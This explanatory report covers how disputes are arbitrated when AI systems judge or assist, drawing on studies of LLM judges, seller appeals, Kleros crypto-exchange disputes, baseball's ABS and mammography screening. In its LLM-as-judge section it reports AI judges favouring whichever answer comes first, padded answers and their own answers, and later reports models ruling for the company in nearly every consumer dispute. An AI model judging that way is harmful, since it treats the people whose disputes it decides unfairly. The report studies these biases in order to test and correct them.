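The draft is clear that a third party holds the money until the ruling, but inconsistent about what happens if the panel misses its four-hour deadline. A table gives the buyer a refund, while the text recommends holding the money and appointing another panel. The recommendation seems much better, since an automatic refund would reward a buyer for overloading the arbiters. The proposal is one person's draft, not an internet standard, and the company behind it would also choose the pool of arbiters. The system still needs a 90-day trial, which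 the draft requires before anyone launches it.

### Order, wording and shared origin

Stone's panels and the second stage in Ruth's house both depend on a language model choosing fairly between two sides. The best-known measurements of this are in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked models which of two chatbot answers was better, then swapped their order and asked again. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of the pairs and Claude v1 for only 24%. When the verdict changed, the models mostly favoured whichever answer came first.

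The researchers also padded some answers with reworded repetitions. GPT-4 preferred the padded version 9% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred it 91% of the time. The evidence that models favour their own answers was weaker. GPT-4 favoured its own answers by about 10 percentage points more than human judges did, and Claude v1 by about 25, but GPT-3.5 didn't favour its own. The researchers thought they had too little data for a firm conclusion.

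All these models are more than three years old, and newer ones may well be less affected by the order of the sides. A wrong choice between chatbot answers is also more likely to be harmless than a wrong choice between two commands to a heater. Anyone who uses a model as an arbiter can easily repeat the order test by running each dispute twice, with the sides swapped the second time, and sending it to someone else if the verdict changes. Without that check, Ruth's temperature could depend on which agent's message arrived first.

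Persuasive argument can also help a judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI judges answered questions about a text they couldn't read. They were right 48% of the time on their own and 76% of the time after two stronger models had argued for opposite answers. But both sides had equally capable advocates, whereas a customer may have only two angry lines to set against a company's well-drafted reply.

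In the smart-home tests, every language model came from the same provider. When an arbiter shares a provider with both agents, there is no reason to expect it to favour either one's style, but it may well make the same mistake as both.

### Appeals by online sellers

When a marketplace penalises a seller, for example after a product complaint, the seller can appeal. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) studies a platform where one reviewer screens each appeal and a senior reviewer re-examines those the first rejects. The researchers, two of whom work at Amazon, built a system meant to reach the same decision as the senior reviewer.

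They noticed that senior reviewers often overturn a rejection because they have checked more, and less often because they have reasoned better from the same file. They therefore had a language model rewrite old cases as chains that run from evidence to a check, from the check to a finding, and from the finding to a decision. An invoice, for example, leads to a search of the supplier registry, which confirms the supplier and supports approval. Given a new appeal, the system works as follows:

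1. It lists the first reviewer's reasons for the rejection.
2. It retrieves 20 similar past cases and keeps the 5 most relevant.
3. It finds the checks that settled the same objections in those cases.
4. It searches the new file for evidence that would support each check.
5. It approves or rejects the appeal, or, if the evidence for a critical check is missing, asks for the missing document.

One seller's case began when a customer received food that was three months past its date. The seller sent purchase orders and stock records, an outside inspection confirmed that the warehouse stored the food properly, and reviewers contacted the supplier. Only one of 4,523 transactions had such a defect. The seller won after 107 days, an outcome that a model given only the original complaint could hardly have predicted.

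| Method | Agreement with the senior reviewer |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 70.8% |
| Language model that must support each check and can request information | 87.5% |
| Most common outcome of similar cases | 37.0% |
| Language model given similar cases as plain text | 63.0% |
| The same, with checks and requests | 66.7% |
| Full system | 95.8% |

The gap between 70.8% and 95.8% was measured on only 27 cases. The senior reviewers had overturned the rejection in 19 of them, so a program that approved every appeal would have scored 70.4%. A request for more information could also count as agreement if the file lacked the evidence for an essential check, but methods that could only approve or reject could not earn credit this way.

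The percentages seem to have different denominators. The figures of 70.8%, 87.5% and 95.8% fit 17, 21 and 23 correct answers out of 24, while 37.0% and 63.0% fit 10 and 17 out of 27. Du and colleagues conclude that past cases in plain text confuse the model, because its score dropped from 70.8% to 63.0%. If these fractions are right, the model got 17 cases right both times, and the score dropped because the total included three more cases.

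The live results are more convincing. The system ran in the platform's appeal process for four weeks starting in January 2026. It matched the senior reviewer in 132 of 136 cases (97.1%), although the paper also gives the rate as 96.3%. The senior reviewer had approved all 47 appeals that the system approved, but with so few cases, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 6%.

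Du and colleagues attribute the mismatches to missing tools, not faulty reasoning. They say that reviewers had used tools the system lacked, such as a physical check of the stock, and that the system correctly asked for more information. Their published rates support this for three of the four mismatches, but in the fourth the system must have rejected an appeal that the senior reviewer granted. A marketplace may prefer that kind of mistake to reinstating a dishonest seller, but an honest seller loses income. The study also judges the system against the senior reviewers' decisions, which can be wrong too.

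### The same 99 disputes before three models

One model's high rate of agreement with jurors is a poor guide to how often another model will agree with them. Kleros, an online dispute service, sends cases to randomly selected panels of crowdsourced jurors. In *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, published by Wolters Kluwer, three people from Kleros describe giving 99 of its cases to language models. The cases were complaints by customers of Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, about problems such as unauthorised withdrawals and failed transfers. The models received the same decision rules as the jurors.

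| Model | Consumer won | Company won |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

Opus 4.7's total was closer than ChatGPT's to the human jurors' total, but the article doesn't include the jurors' total or show how often each model agreed with them on individual cases. Readers therefore can't tell which model was the better judge.

The two versions of Claude agreed on 88 cases, but two judges who nearly always side with the company will agree on most cases anyway. Of the 14 consumers who won under the older version, only 4 won under the newer one, while one consumer who lost under the older version won under the newer. If each of these 11 changes had been equally likely to favor either side, a split at least as uneven as ten to one would happen only about once in 85 times.

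The article attributes the change to how the models applied the burden of proof. One customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card they hadn't used since 2022, and Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 treated this as a strong case of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 found Lemon's defence weak but ruled that the customer hadn't proved the claim.

Either ruling is defensible, so the rules apparently left enough room for a software update to change who had to prove what. The next customer with a forgotten card would have lost under the same written procedure. A protocol that uses an AI arbiter should state the burden of proof explicitly. It should also name the model and its version, because a company that knows which model favours companies has an obvious reason to write that one into its terms.

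### Baseball's appeal from the umpire

In baseball, an umpire calls a pitch a strike if it passes through an imaginary zone above home plate and the batter doesn't swing. Since the 2026 season, players in Major League Baseball have been able to challenge these calls before a machine, the Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS). It applies a fixed definition of the zone to camera measurements, so it is closer to a ruler than to a language model that weighs arguments. The protocol around it is unusually complete, as *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System* (2026) shows:

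- Only the batter, the pitcher or the catcher may challenge, by tapping the cap or helmet within about two seconds and without help from teammates or coaches.
- Each team starts with two challenges. It keeps a challenge that succeeds and loses one that fails.
- A team that begins an extra inning with none left gets one more.
- The umpire's call applies until the result appears. In trials, this took about 14 seconds.
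- If the cameras fail to track the pitch, the call stands and the team keeps its challenge.

Over the regular season, players made 10,557 challenges and the system overturned 5,686 calls, or 54%, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Catchers, who squat directly behind the plate, won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. The overall rate rose to 59% (71 of 121) in the first two rounds of the playoffs, according to the Associated Press' *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason*.

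As with insurers, the overturn rate isn't an error rate, since players in the 2025 trials challenged only 2.6% of the calls. The rationing shapes the rate too. A player can apply the same break-even rule as a benefits office deciding whether to keep paying. If an overturned call is worth *G* runs and a lost challenge would cost *L* runs later, he should challenge when the chance that the umpire is wrong exceeds

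*L* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose a challenge is worth 0.1 runs. With the bases full in a close game, an overturned call might be worth 0.5 runs, so a 17% chance of success is enough to justify a challenge. With the bases empty in the first inning, it might be worth 0.05 runs, so the player should be at least 67% sure. Atlanta's manager gave his players much the same advice. Near the end of a game, an unused challenge is worth almost nothing, so challenging makes sense even when success is unlikely. This probably explains, without any improvement in umpiring, why the overturn rate in the trials fell from 60% in the first three innings to 43% in the seventh and eighth.

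Baseball has an advantage over insurers because the league can count the wrong calls that nobody challenged. Its cameras tracked all but 4 of the 88,534 pitches in the trials.

Teams get a limited number of challenges to keep games short. In minor-league trials, games averaged 5.8 reviews when each team had three challenges and 3.9 when each had two, and most fans wanted no more than four. That is a fair reason in a sport, but two failed challenges can leave a team unable to contest an obvious mistake. The Dodgers' manager also barred the outfielder Andy Pages from challenging after he had lost 14 of 25 challenges in the regular season and another in the playoffs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026). It would be wrong for a benefits office to restrict claimants' appeals in these ways.

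Baseball players accept the rulings of the automated ball-strike system (ABS) partly because the league has defined what counts as a strike. The rulebook describes a three-dimensional zone, but when ABS used one, it called strikes on pitches that just nicked the zone's edges. A version that measured pitches at the front of the plate called strikes on slow curveballs that landed in the dirt. The league settled on a flat rectangle over the middle of the plate because its rulings looked right to people who knew the game. There is no comparable definition for deciding whether a customer has proved fraud.

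### An AI draft with a human signature

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* handles disputes between people or companies, for now only two-party construction contract disputes without an oral hearing. Both sides have to agree to use it. The software summarises their documents, they correct the summaries, and it then analyses the issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator decides the case, revising the draft as needed and issuing the award.

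The parties never see the draft, so they can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote it or signed it after a quick look. The association says cases end 20% to 25% sooner and cost at least 35% less. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the association estimates a drop from 60–75 days to 30–45, which would cut the time by at least 40%. Neither estimate measures whether the awards are right.

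The human signature also has a legal purpose. Amy Schmitz, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, doubts that American courts would enforce an award that no human had approved. In LaPaglia v. Valve, the losing side claimed in a petition that an arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the dispute. The court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, so it didn't rule on whether that would have been allowed. In January 2026 California's Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

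### Who reviews the AI arbiter

Under Stone's protocol, the loser of a small dispute before AI arbiters has 12 hours to appeal again and pays one and a half times the original fee. Five AI arbiters from a different part of the pool then hear the case, instead of three, and at least four have to agree. Their ruling is final. Stone also recommends using several model providers, watching for pairs of arbiters that rule alike too often, and having an independent panel recheck a random sample of rulings.

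A different provider doesn't guarantee a different opinion, since models from companies with no known connection can share nearly all their mistakes. A model's name can also be a poor guide to how it will rule. In the 99 disputes, Opus 4.8 disagreed with Opus 4.7 on 11 cases. It disagreed with ChatGPT on at most 8, because Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT found for the consumer only 5 and 3 times respectively. A customer who lost before ChatGPT and chose Claude for the appeal might therefore get a judge that rules in much the same way.

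The Kleros article proposes panels of several models, perhaps dozens, to average out their leanings. Averaging removes a leaning only if other models lean the other way. A panel of the three tested models, deciding by majority, would have found for the consumer in 4 to 7 of the 99 cases. It would mostly have outvoted Opus 4.7, although Opus's total was closer to the jurors' than ChatGPT's was.

Appealing an AI arbiter's rulings to a second model may not reduce errors, even if the two models are independent. Suppose the first model gets 100 of 1,000 rulings wrong, and a second, equally accurate model decides all 1,000 again. If their mistakes are independent, the second model corrects 90 errors and introduces 90 new ones. If it repeats 60 of the first model's errors, it corrects 40 and introduces 40. Either way, 100 rulings are still wrong. Independence becomes useful when a better-informed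 arbiter reviews the rulings on which the models disagree, because these include 90 of the first model's errors instead of 40.

On appeal, better information may matter more than a different model. In Du and colleagues' study, senior reviewers overturned rejections largely because they consulted registries, suppliers and warehouses. A second model that reads only the original file would miss any evidence left out of it, such as an invoice. Whoever reviews an AI arbiter's decisions, human or machine, therefore needs the power to request documents and check facts. A marketplace that cuts those checks to save money will lose much of the benefit of its appeals.

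Courts can do little to correct errors in private arbitration. According to Bloomberg Government, American courts can set an award aside if the arbitrator exceeded her powers, misbehaved or was biased, but they generally can't examine her reasoning. One law professor doubts that even an invented legal citation would be enough to overturn an award. If the human arbitrator overlooks an error in an AI draft, the loser may have no way to get it corrected.

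Baseball has no second appeal either, but the league checks the measurements that go into the machine. The strike zone depends on the batter's height, and a one-inch error in that height would move the top of the zone by about half an inch on every pitch he faces. Independent testers measure the players before the season, and a research institute confirms the results. An organisation with an AI arbiter could do something similar before installing a new version, by running old disputes through both versions and having people read the cases whose outcome changes, which at Lemon would have meant 11 files.

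## How arbitration is tested and what the tests found

Giving old disputes to a new arbiter shows which rulings would change, but testing whether rulings are right requires cases where the correct answer eventually becomes known. Most of the good evidence on arbitration therefore comes from breast cancer screening, and there is hardly any comparable evidence on home care or loans.

### What to count

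In a French experiment, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave four radiologists mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each mammogram came with marks from an earlier reader, either an AI system or one of five other radiologists. The four could accept, delete or add marks, and their verdict was final. Each radiologist gave a verdict on each breast, for a total of 1,760 verdicts.

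| Earlier reading | Radiologist kept the result | Radiologist changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (1,314) | 1,246 | 68 |
| Wrong (446) | 233 | 213 |

A test of arbitration should report:

- the errors corrected, here 213;
- the errors left standing, here 233;
- the wrongful overrules, which are those of the 68 reversals of correct readings where the earlier reader was the AI;
- the number of cases sent to arbitration, here all of them, because the radiologists checked every image;
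- the time taken, which determines whether a clinic can afford the protocol.

The share of correct results rose from 74.7% to 82.9%. These percentages don't show that the radiologists also overturned 68 correct readings, 13 of which had found a cancer. A count of the remaining errors should also include mistakes on which both sides agree, even if those never reach the arbiter.

### Why the AI system's accuracy is a poor guide

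Developers usually report how accurate the AI system is on its own. That figure is a poor guide to the accuracy of the final decisions, because an arbiter can overturn the system's correct decisions or fix its mistakes.

Suppose a radiologist finds 70 of 100 cancers, and an arbiter always upholds her when she finds a cancer that the AI missed. System A finds 85 cancers, including 15 that she missed. Those 15 are so faint that the arbiter recalls only 3 of the women, so the programme finds 73 cancers. System B finds 78 cancers, including 10 that she missed but that anyone can see once they know where to look. The arbiter recalls 9 of those women, so the programme finds 79. The programme finds more cancers with System B, even though System B finds fewer on its own, because the arbiter accepts more of its additional detections.

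Similarly, if a system keeps raising false alarms over harmless specks of calcium that any arbiter dismisses at a glance, its poor specificity takes up arbiters' time but causes hardly any needless recalls.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a review that pooled six studies, found that introducing AI cut recalls by 20% in a Danish screening programme and raised them by 13% in a Spanish one. It concluded that the direction seems to depend on the programme's threshold and how it arbitrates disagreements, not on the algorithm. How well AI performs also depends on what it is compared with. *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* (2024), an Australian simulation study, starts from the observation that AI compares well with individual radiologists but can't match a whole programme with several readers.

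### What each kind of test can show

| Test | Who arbitrates | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of old rulings | Nobody, since researchers reuse past decisions | Workload across very large numbers of cases | Past arbiters never saw the AI's opinion |
| Simulated arbiter | A computer, with an assumed accuracy | How good an arbiter would have to be | Doesn't show whether a real arbiter is that good |
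| Live arbiters on old cases | Professionals, with the truth already on file | Corrections and wrongful overrules | Nothing is at stake for the patient |
| Trial in use | The usual staff | Effects on real patients | The truth about dismissed cases takes years to emerge |
| Planted errors | Professionals, given advice that researchers made wrong | Whether people notice bad advice | The errors may be unlike a system's own |

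The weakness of a replay is easy to miss. Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, replayed 275,900 screening cases from Britain and Hungary with AI in place of the second reader:

1. If the AI and the original first reader agreed, their verdict stood.
2. If they disagreed and the case had gone to arbitration at the time, the old arbitration ruling decided it.
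3. If they disagreed and there had been no arbitration, the original second reader's opinion decided it.

The last rule applies when the two original readers had agreed with each other, so the second reader's opinion always went against the AI. The replay therefore counted a cancer as missed if both radiologists had overlooked it in 2015, even if the AI found it. It also dismissed the AI's false alarms about women whom both had cleared, without anyone having to review them.

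This helps explain why the replay found slightly fewer cancers with AI at every site, for example 8.6 instead of 8.8 per 1,000 women across the British sites. In *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* (2025), the AI flagged 152 of the 379 mammograms from women with an *interval cancer*, one diagnosed between screening rounds after a normal screening result, yet detection in the simulated screening fell by 0.1 per 1,000. The Norwegian study by Larsen and colleagues made the opposite assumption, that the consensus meeting would have agreed with the AI about every cancer, but neither assumption shows what a real panel would have done.

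Marinovich, Lotter and Waddell, in the *Journal of Medical Screening*, asked instead how good the arbiter would have to be. They paired an AI system with one radiologist on 108,970 screens from Western Australia. The two disagreed on 20,120 screens, nearly a fifth, on which no arbiter had ruled. In each of 1,000 simulations, they assigned these screens random probabilities of recall. They also varied the share of cancers and of healthy women that the simulated arbiter would recall.

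The programme actually found 6.97 cancers per 1,000 screens. With an arbiter who recalled every disputed cancer, it would have found 7.30, or about 36 more cancers in the whole group. For the improvement to be more than 95% certain, the arbiter had to recall at least 63% of the disputed interval cancers, even if she recalled all the disputed cancers that the programme had found at screening. If she recalled only 80% of those, she had to recall 91% of the interval cancers. These targets are demanding because interval cancers are, by definition, ones that the original screening missed. If she recalled more than 6.5% of the healthy women in dispute, the programme's recall rate would exceed its actual 3.38%.

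Trials in actual use avoid such assumptions, but they usually test a whole programme at once. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. According to AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the double-reading group later had an interval cancer, and sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. The difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be due to chance, but it's reassuring that the AI group didn't have more. The result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the AI and how much arbitration added or removed.

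Follow-up also has to be long enough. In Germany's PRAIM study, Eisemann and colleagues required at least 200 days of follow-up after screening. That is enough time to complete the tests on recalled women, but too short to find most of the cancers missed when radiologists rejected an AI alert.

Testers can also run a system silently and record what it would have done. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, Bieber and colleagues, 2020) recommends this for the riskier capabilities of military systems. This tests the system safely, but it can't test the arbiter, who has nothing to rule on.

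### The British arbitration study

The most informative test so far had professionals arbitrate thousands of old cases whose outcomes were already recorded. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) selected 50,000 women from two London screening centres. They excluded 4,398, nearly all because the AI system couldn't process their images, which left 45,602. The system came from Google, where several of the researchers work. The study was publicly funded.

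The researchers applied two versions of the protocol to every woman's case. The human version used the opinions of the two people who had originally read her mammogram. The AI version kept the first reader's opinion and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. One centre arbitrates only disagreements, while the other arbitrates every recall, even when both readers agree. These rules led to 8,732 arbitrations, 3,449 in the human version and 5,283 in the AI version.

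Twenty-two accredited readers then arbitrated all of them in pairs, in batches of ten, outside their working hours. They looked at the current images and any from the previous screening round before they saw the earlier readers' opinions, including the AI's marks on the image. They had watched a ten-minute video about the system and studied 100 practice cases with the answers, but only one of the 22 had used AI before.

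A woman counted as a cancer case if she was diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram. There were 723 such women: 352 whose cancer the original screening had found, 136 with an interval cancer and 235 whose cancer was found at the next round, three years later. The original screening had missed the last two groups, although individual readers had flagged some of these women, so even good sensitivity on this measure is only about 50%. In the table, "before" counts a woman as recalled if either reader flagged her.

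| | Two humans, before | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| Cancers found at screening | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancers | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancers | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

Arbitration cut the AI version's lead in sensitivity from nearly ten percentage points to 1.2. The remaining lead could be due to chance. In exchange, the panels removed most of the false alarms. Warren and colleagues aimed to show that the AI version was no more than five points worse on sensitivity or specificity, and it easily met that standard. Five points is a generous margin for specificity, because it would allow more than 2,200 extra false alarms in this group, and they acknowledge that a smaller margin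 would have been possible.

All 352 of these women had their cancers found at screening. When new panels arbitrated the same cases with the same two human opinions, they caught only 92.6% of the cancers and missed 26. Professionals evidently don't reproduce each other's rulings, or perhaps they judge differently when no patient is waiting. If the researchers had compared the AI version with the historical outcome, it would have appeared to lose 27 cancers, though nearly all of that loss comes from repeating the arbitration. They avoided this mistake by having the same people arbitrate both versions.

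The effect on workload depended on the centre's rules. Arbitrations rose 142%, from 891 to 2,158, at the centre that sent only disagreements to arbitration, and 22%, from 2,558 to 3,125, at the centre that already sent every recall. Both centres needed only half as many ordinary readings.

Nobody timed the arbitrations, so Warren and colleagues assumed that each takes five times as long as a single reading. They report overall savings of 36% and 44%, but their own counts seem to give about a third at both centres under that assumption. The saving is still fairly robust, since AI would save time at the centre with the steep increase unless an arbitration took more than about 18 times as long as a reading. But arbitration often falls to senior staff, so an hour saved on reading may not make up for an extra hour of arbitration.

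### What the panels did with the AI's decisions

Warren and colleagues report that the panels correctly overruled the AI for 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged for recall, and wrongly overruled it for 93 women with cancer. Their published rates also allow rough estimates for the cases the AI did not flag.

| | Women with cancer (723) | Healthy women (44,879) |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, error corrected | About 12 | 2,307 |
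| AI wrong, error left standing | About 274 | 817 |
| AI right, wrongly overruled | 93 | About 600 |
| AI right, result upheld | About 344 | About 41,100 |

The estimated 600 are healthy women whom the first reader flagged, the AI cleared and the panel recalled. These recalls are also wrongful overrules, although the paper doesn't discuss them. A needless recall does much less harm than a missed cancer, but it still causes anxiety and perhaps leads to a biopsy.

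Of the 274 cancers still missed, about 250 never reached a panel because neither the first reader nor the AI had flagged them.

### Why the early detections were lost

Of the 93 cancers that the panels wrongly dismissed, 80 were interval or next-round cancers. Finding these cancers early is the main medical reason for adding AI. The AI had flagged about 105 of them, so the panels dismissed roughly three-quarters of its early detections. For interval cancers alone, the panels upheld about a quarter, far below the 63% that Marinovich and colleagues' simulation required in Western Australia.

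The panels couldn't tell the early cancers the AI had found from its false alarms, which explains their decisions better than distrust of the AI does. They recalled about 24% of the women with these cancers and 26% of the healthy women the AI had flagged by mistake. They did far better on cancers that the original screening had found, dismissing only 13 of about 332 that the AI flagged.

Trusting the AI more won't help a panel that can't distinguish early cancers from false alarms. The panel would recall more of both, about 25 healthy women for every additional cancer. It needs better information to improve on that ratio, and Warren and colleagues' review of the 93 cases suggests what was missing.

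The AI's marks often pointed to the wrong place. Experts had recorded the position of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women. The AI had marked something else for 36 of these women, and had marked the right place and nothing else for only 24. When the AI marked the wrong place, the panel correctly judged the marked tissue harmless, although the woman had cancer elsewhere in the breast. It seems harsh to call this a wrongful overrule, even if it has to be counted as one.

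In another 20 cases, the AI had marked the cancer along with other areas. Women whose cancers were dismissed had an average of 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. A panel that finds the first of two marks clearly wrong may examine the second less carefully.

Panels also had earlier images, which the AI didn't use. About 75% of the women whose cancer was dismissed had earlier images, compared with about half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI version. Radiologists usually take a shadow as harmless if it looks the same as it did three years ago. This is right most of the time, but slow-growing cancers can also look unchanged, and in these cases the earlier images misled the panels into overruling the AI.

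The system also gave no reasons for the boxes it drew, no score, and no indication of whether each box marked a suspected lump or calcium deposits. In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 readers "somewhat trusted" it, and 12 thought it was unreliable on calcium deposits. Healthy women made up 8,148 of the 8,732 arbitrations in the two versions, so readers who had learned to dismiss doubtful marks would usually have been right.

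Finally, further tests might not have confirmed some of these cancers even if the panel had recalled the women. A tumour found three years later may have been tiny or absent at the time of the mammogram.

Warren and colleagues suggest letting the AI use earlier images, reducing its false marks, showing its confidence in each mark and telling readers how past cases turned out. They also mention skipping arbitration when the AI is very confident. This would protect some early detections, but only if the AI is very confident about them. If its confidence is highest for large, obvious tumours, the panel would have recalled those women anyway.

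### ScreenTrustCAD

In the Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD, arbiters made decisions about real patients. The trial ran at a Stockholm hospital from April 2021 to June 2022 and included 54,991 women. Two radiologists and an AI system from the company Lunit read each mammogram. This let the researchers compare different pairs of readers on the same women, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. If any of the three flagged a case, radiologists discussed it to reach a consensus. There were 5,480 discussions and 1,348 recalls.

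Karin Dembrower and colleagues later analyzed how the discussions treated each kind of flag in a paper in the journal *Radiology*. The percentages below come from AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, and the last column is their product.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled | Had cancer, of those recalled | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% | 5 |
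| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 10 |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 282 |

About one in 22 of the women flagged only by the AI were recalled after discussion, compared with one in seven of those flagged only by one radiologist. Yet among the women recalled, those flagged only by the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those flagged only by one radiologist. More than half of the women flagged by both radiologists but not by the AI were also recalled after discussion, and 39 out of 40 of those recalled did not have cancer.

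This looks like undue distrust, since the arbiters demanded much stronger evidence from the AI than from a colleague. Dembrower and colleagues think such behaviour may reduce the benefit of AI in screening. They concede another explanation, that cancers flagged only by the AI may be less obvious to a radiologist.

This can't be settled from the figures because they cover only the women who were recalled. At the published rates, arbiters would recall 46 of every 1,000 women flagged only by the AI and find cancer in 10 of them. If none of the other 954 have cancer, the arbiters caught every case with very few false alarms, and the 22% reflects their skill. But the published percentages would be the same if 40 of the 954 had cancer, which would mean the arbiters missed four-fifths of the cases.

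The important figure is how often cancer occurs among the women the arbiters almost recalled, and measuring it requires following the women who went home. The researchers planned to count interval cancers once enough time had passed, but they do not seem to have published the results by October 2026.

The British study offers a partial substitute because it had 39 months of follow-up. Its panels dismissed 2,400 recalls proposed by the AI, and 93 of those women (3.9%) had cancer. They also dismissed about 1,600 flags raised only by the first human reader, and about 24 of those (1.5%) were cancers. Dismissed AI recalls were therefore more likely to be cancers than dismissed flags from the first reader, which fits the idea that arbiters underrate the AI. But the AI's figure drops to about 2%, close to the first reader's, if we count only the women for whom it had marked the right spot. The study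 gives some evidence that arbiters distrust the AI unduly, but the case is weaker than the Swedish table makes it look.

The French experiment comes closer to isolating distrust, because Sossavi and colleagues randomly decided whether to tell the radiologists who had made the earlier reading. When the radiologists knew the earlier reader was the AI, they corrected an error in 19.1% of readings, compared with 13.6% when they didn't know. Allowing for whether the earlier reading was right, the radiologists were about twice as likely to reach a correct final verdict after an AI reading as after a human one.

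So the label made radiologists more careful, with good results overall. The AI's mistakes were often easy to recognise, which may also have helped. The radiologists corrected 63% of its false alarms over large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those over benign lumps, which look more like cancer. The study had only four such radiologists, and 85 of the 220 women had cancer, compared with well under 1% in ordinary screening. Radiologists who see cancer that often may judge differently from those who rarely see it.

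### Reviewers who accept planted errors

In other experiments, researchers deliberately make the AI's advice wrong and check whether people notice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two forms of automation bias. A *commission error* is following wrong advice despite evidence against it, and an *omission error* is failing to act because the system raised no alarm. These experiments mostly test for commission errors.

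In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that this group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time in the group given errors, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

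Both groups were scored on all six cases, and both received sound advice on three of them. If the whole gap came from the other three, it was about 28 points on those cases. The physicians were also free to ignore ChatGPT, and only about 70% of them consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

However, the comparison group received correct advice, so part of its lead came from the benefit of that advice. To show that bad advice does harm, an experiment also needs a group that gets no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that had such a baseline. Correct AI support made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while incorrect support reduced accuracy significantly below what the professionals achieved alone.

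Radiologists are vulnerable too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, calls an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate available. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, AI suggestion right | Correct ratings, AI suggestion wrong |
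|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong answer more than half the time. According to the review, no real AI system was used, so the figures measure how radiologists responded to advice that supposedly came from a machine. The suggestions were also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which is a high error rate, although one might expect frequent errors to make people more suspicious.

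The evidence from hiring is more limited. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites an experiment in which about 60% of the participants who saw a biased hiring algorithm did not recognise the bias, even when the researchers prompted them to look for it. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) describes research on recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but with a better one they did worse than inexperienced colleagues, presumably because they stopped making an effort. A better system may therefore not need less supervision, since its remaining errors may go unchecked. There seems to be no comparable experiment in lending.

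Recruiters can also overrule too much. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service-sector firms in which managers who more often made exceptions to job test results ended up with worse hires on average. This is only an association, since having few applicants may force a manager both to make exceptions and to accept weaker staff. The review also warns against concluding that less human discretion is always better.

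### Warnings and explanations

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, reports a follow-up trial of a remedy. The trial gave 72 physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a traffic-light signal and a score for each recommendation. The score was the average rating from three language models of different families. Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without them, although the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

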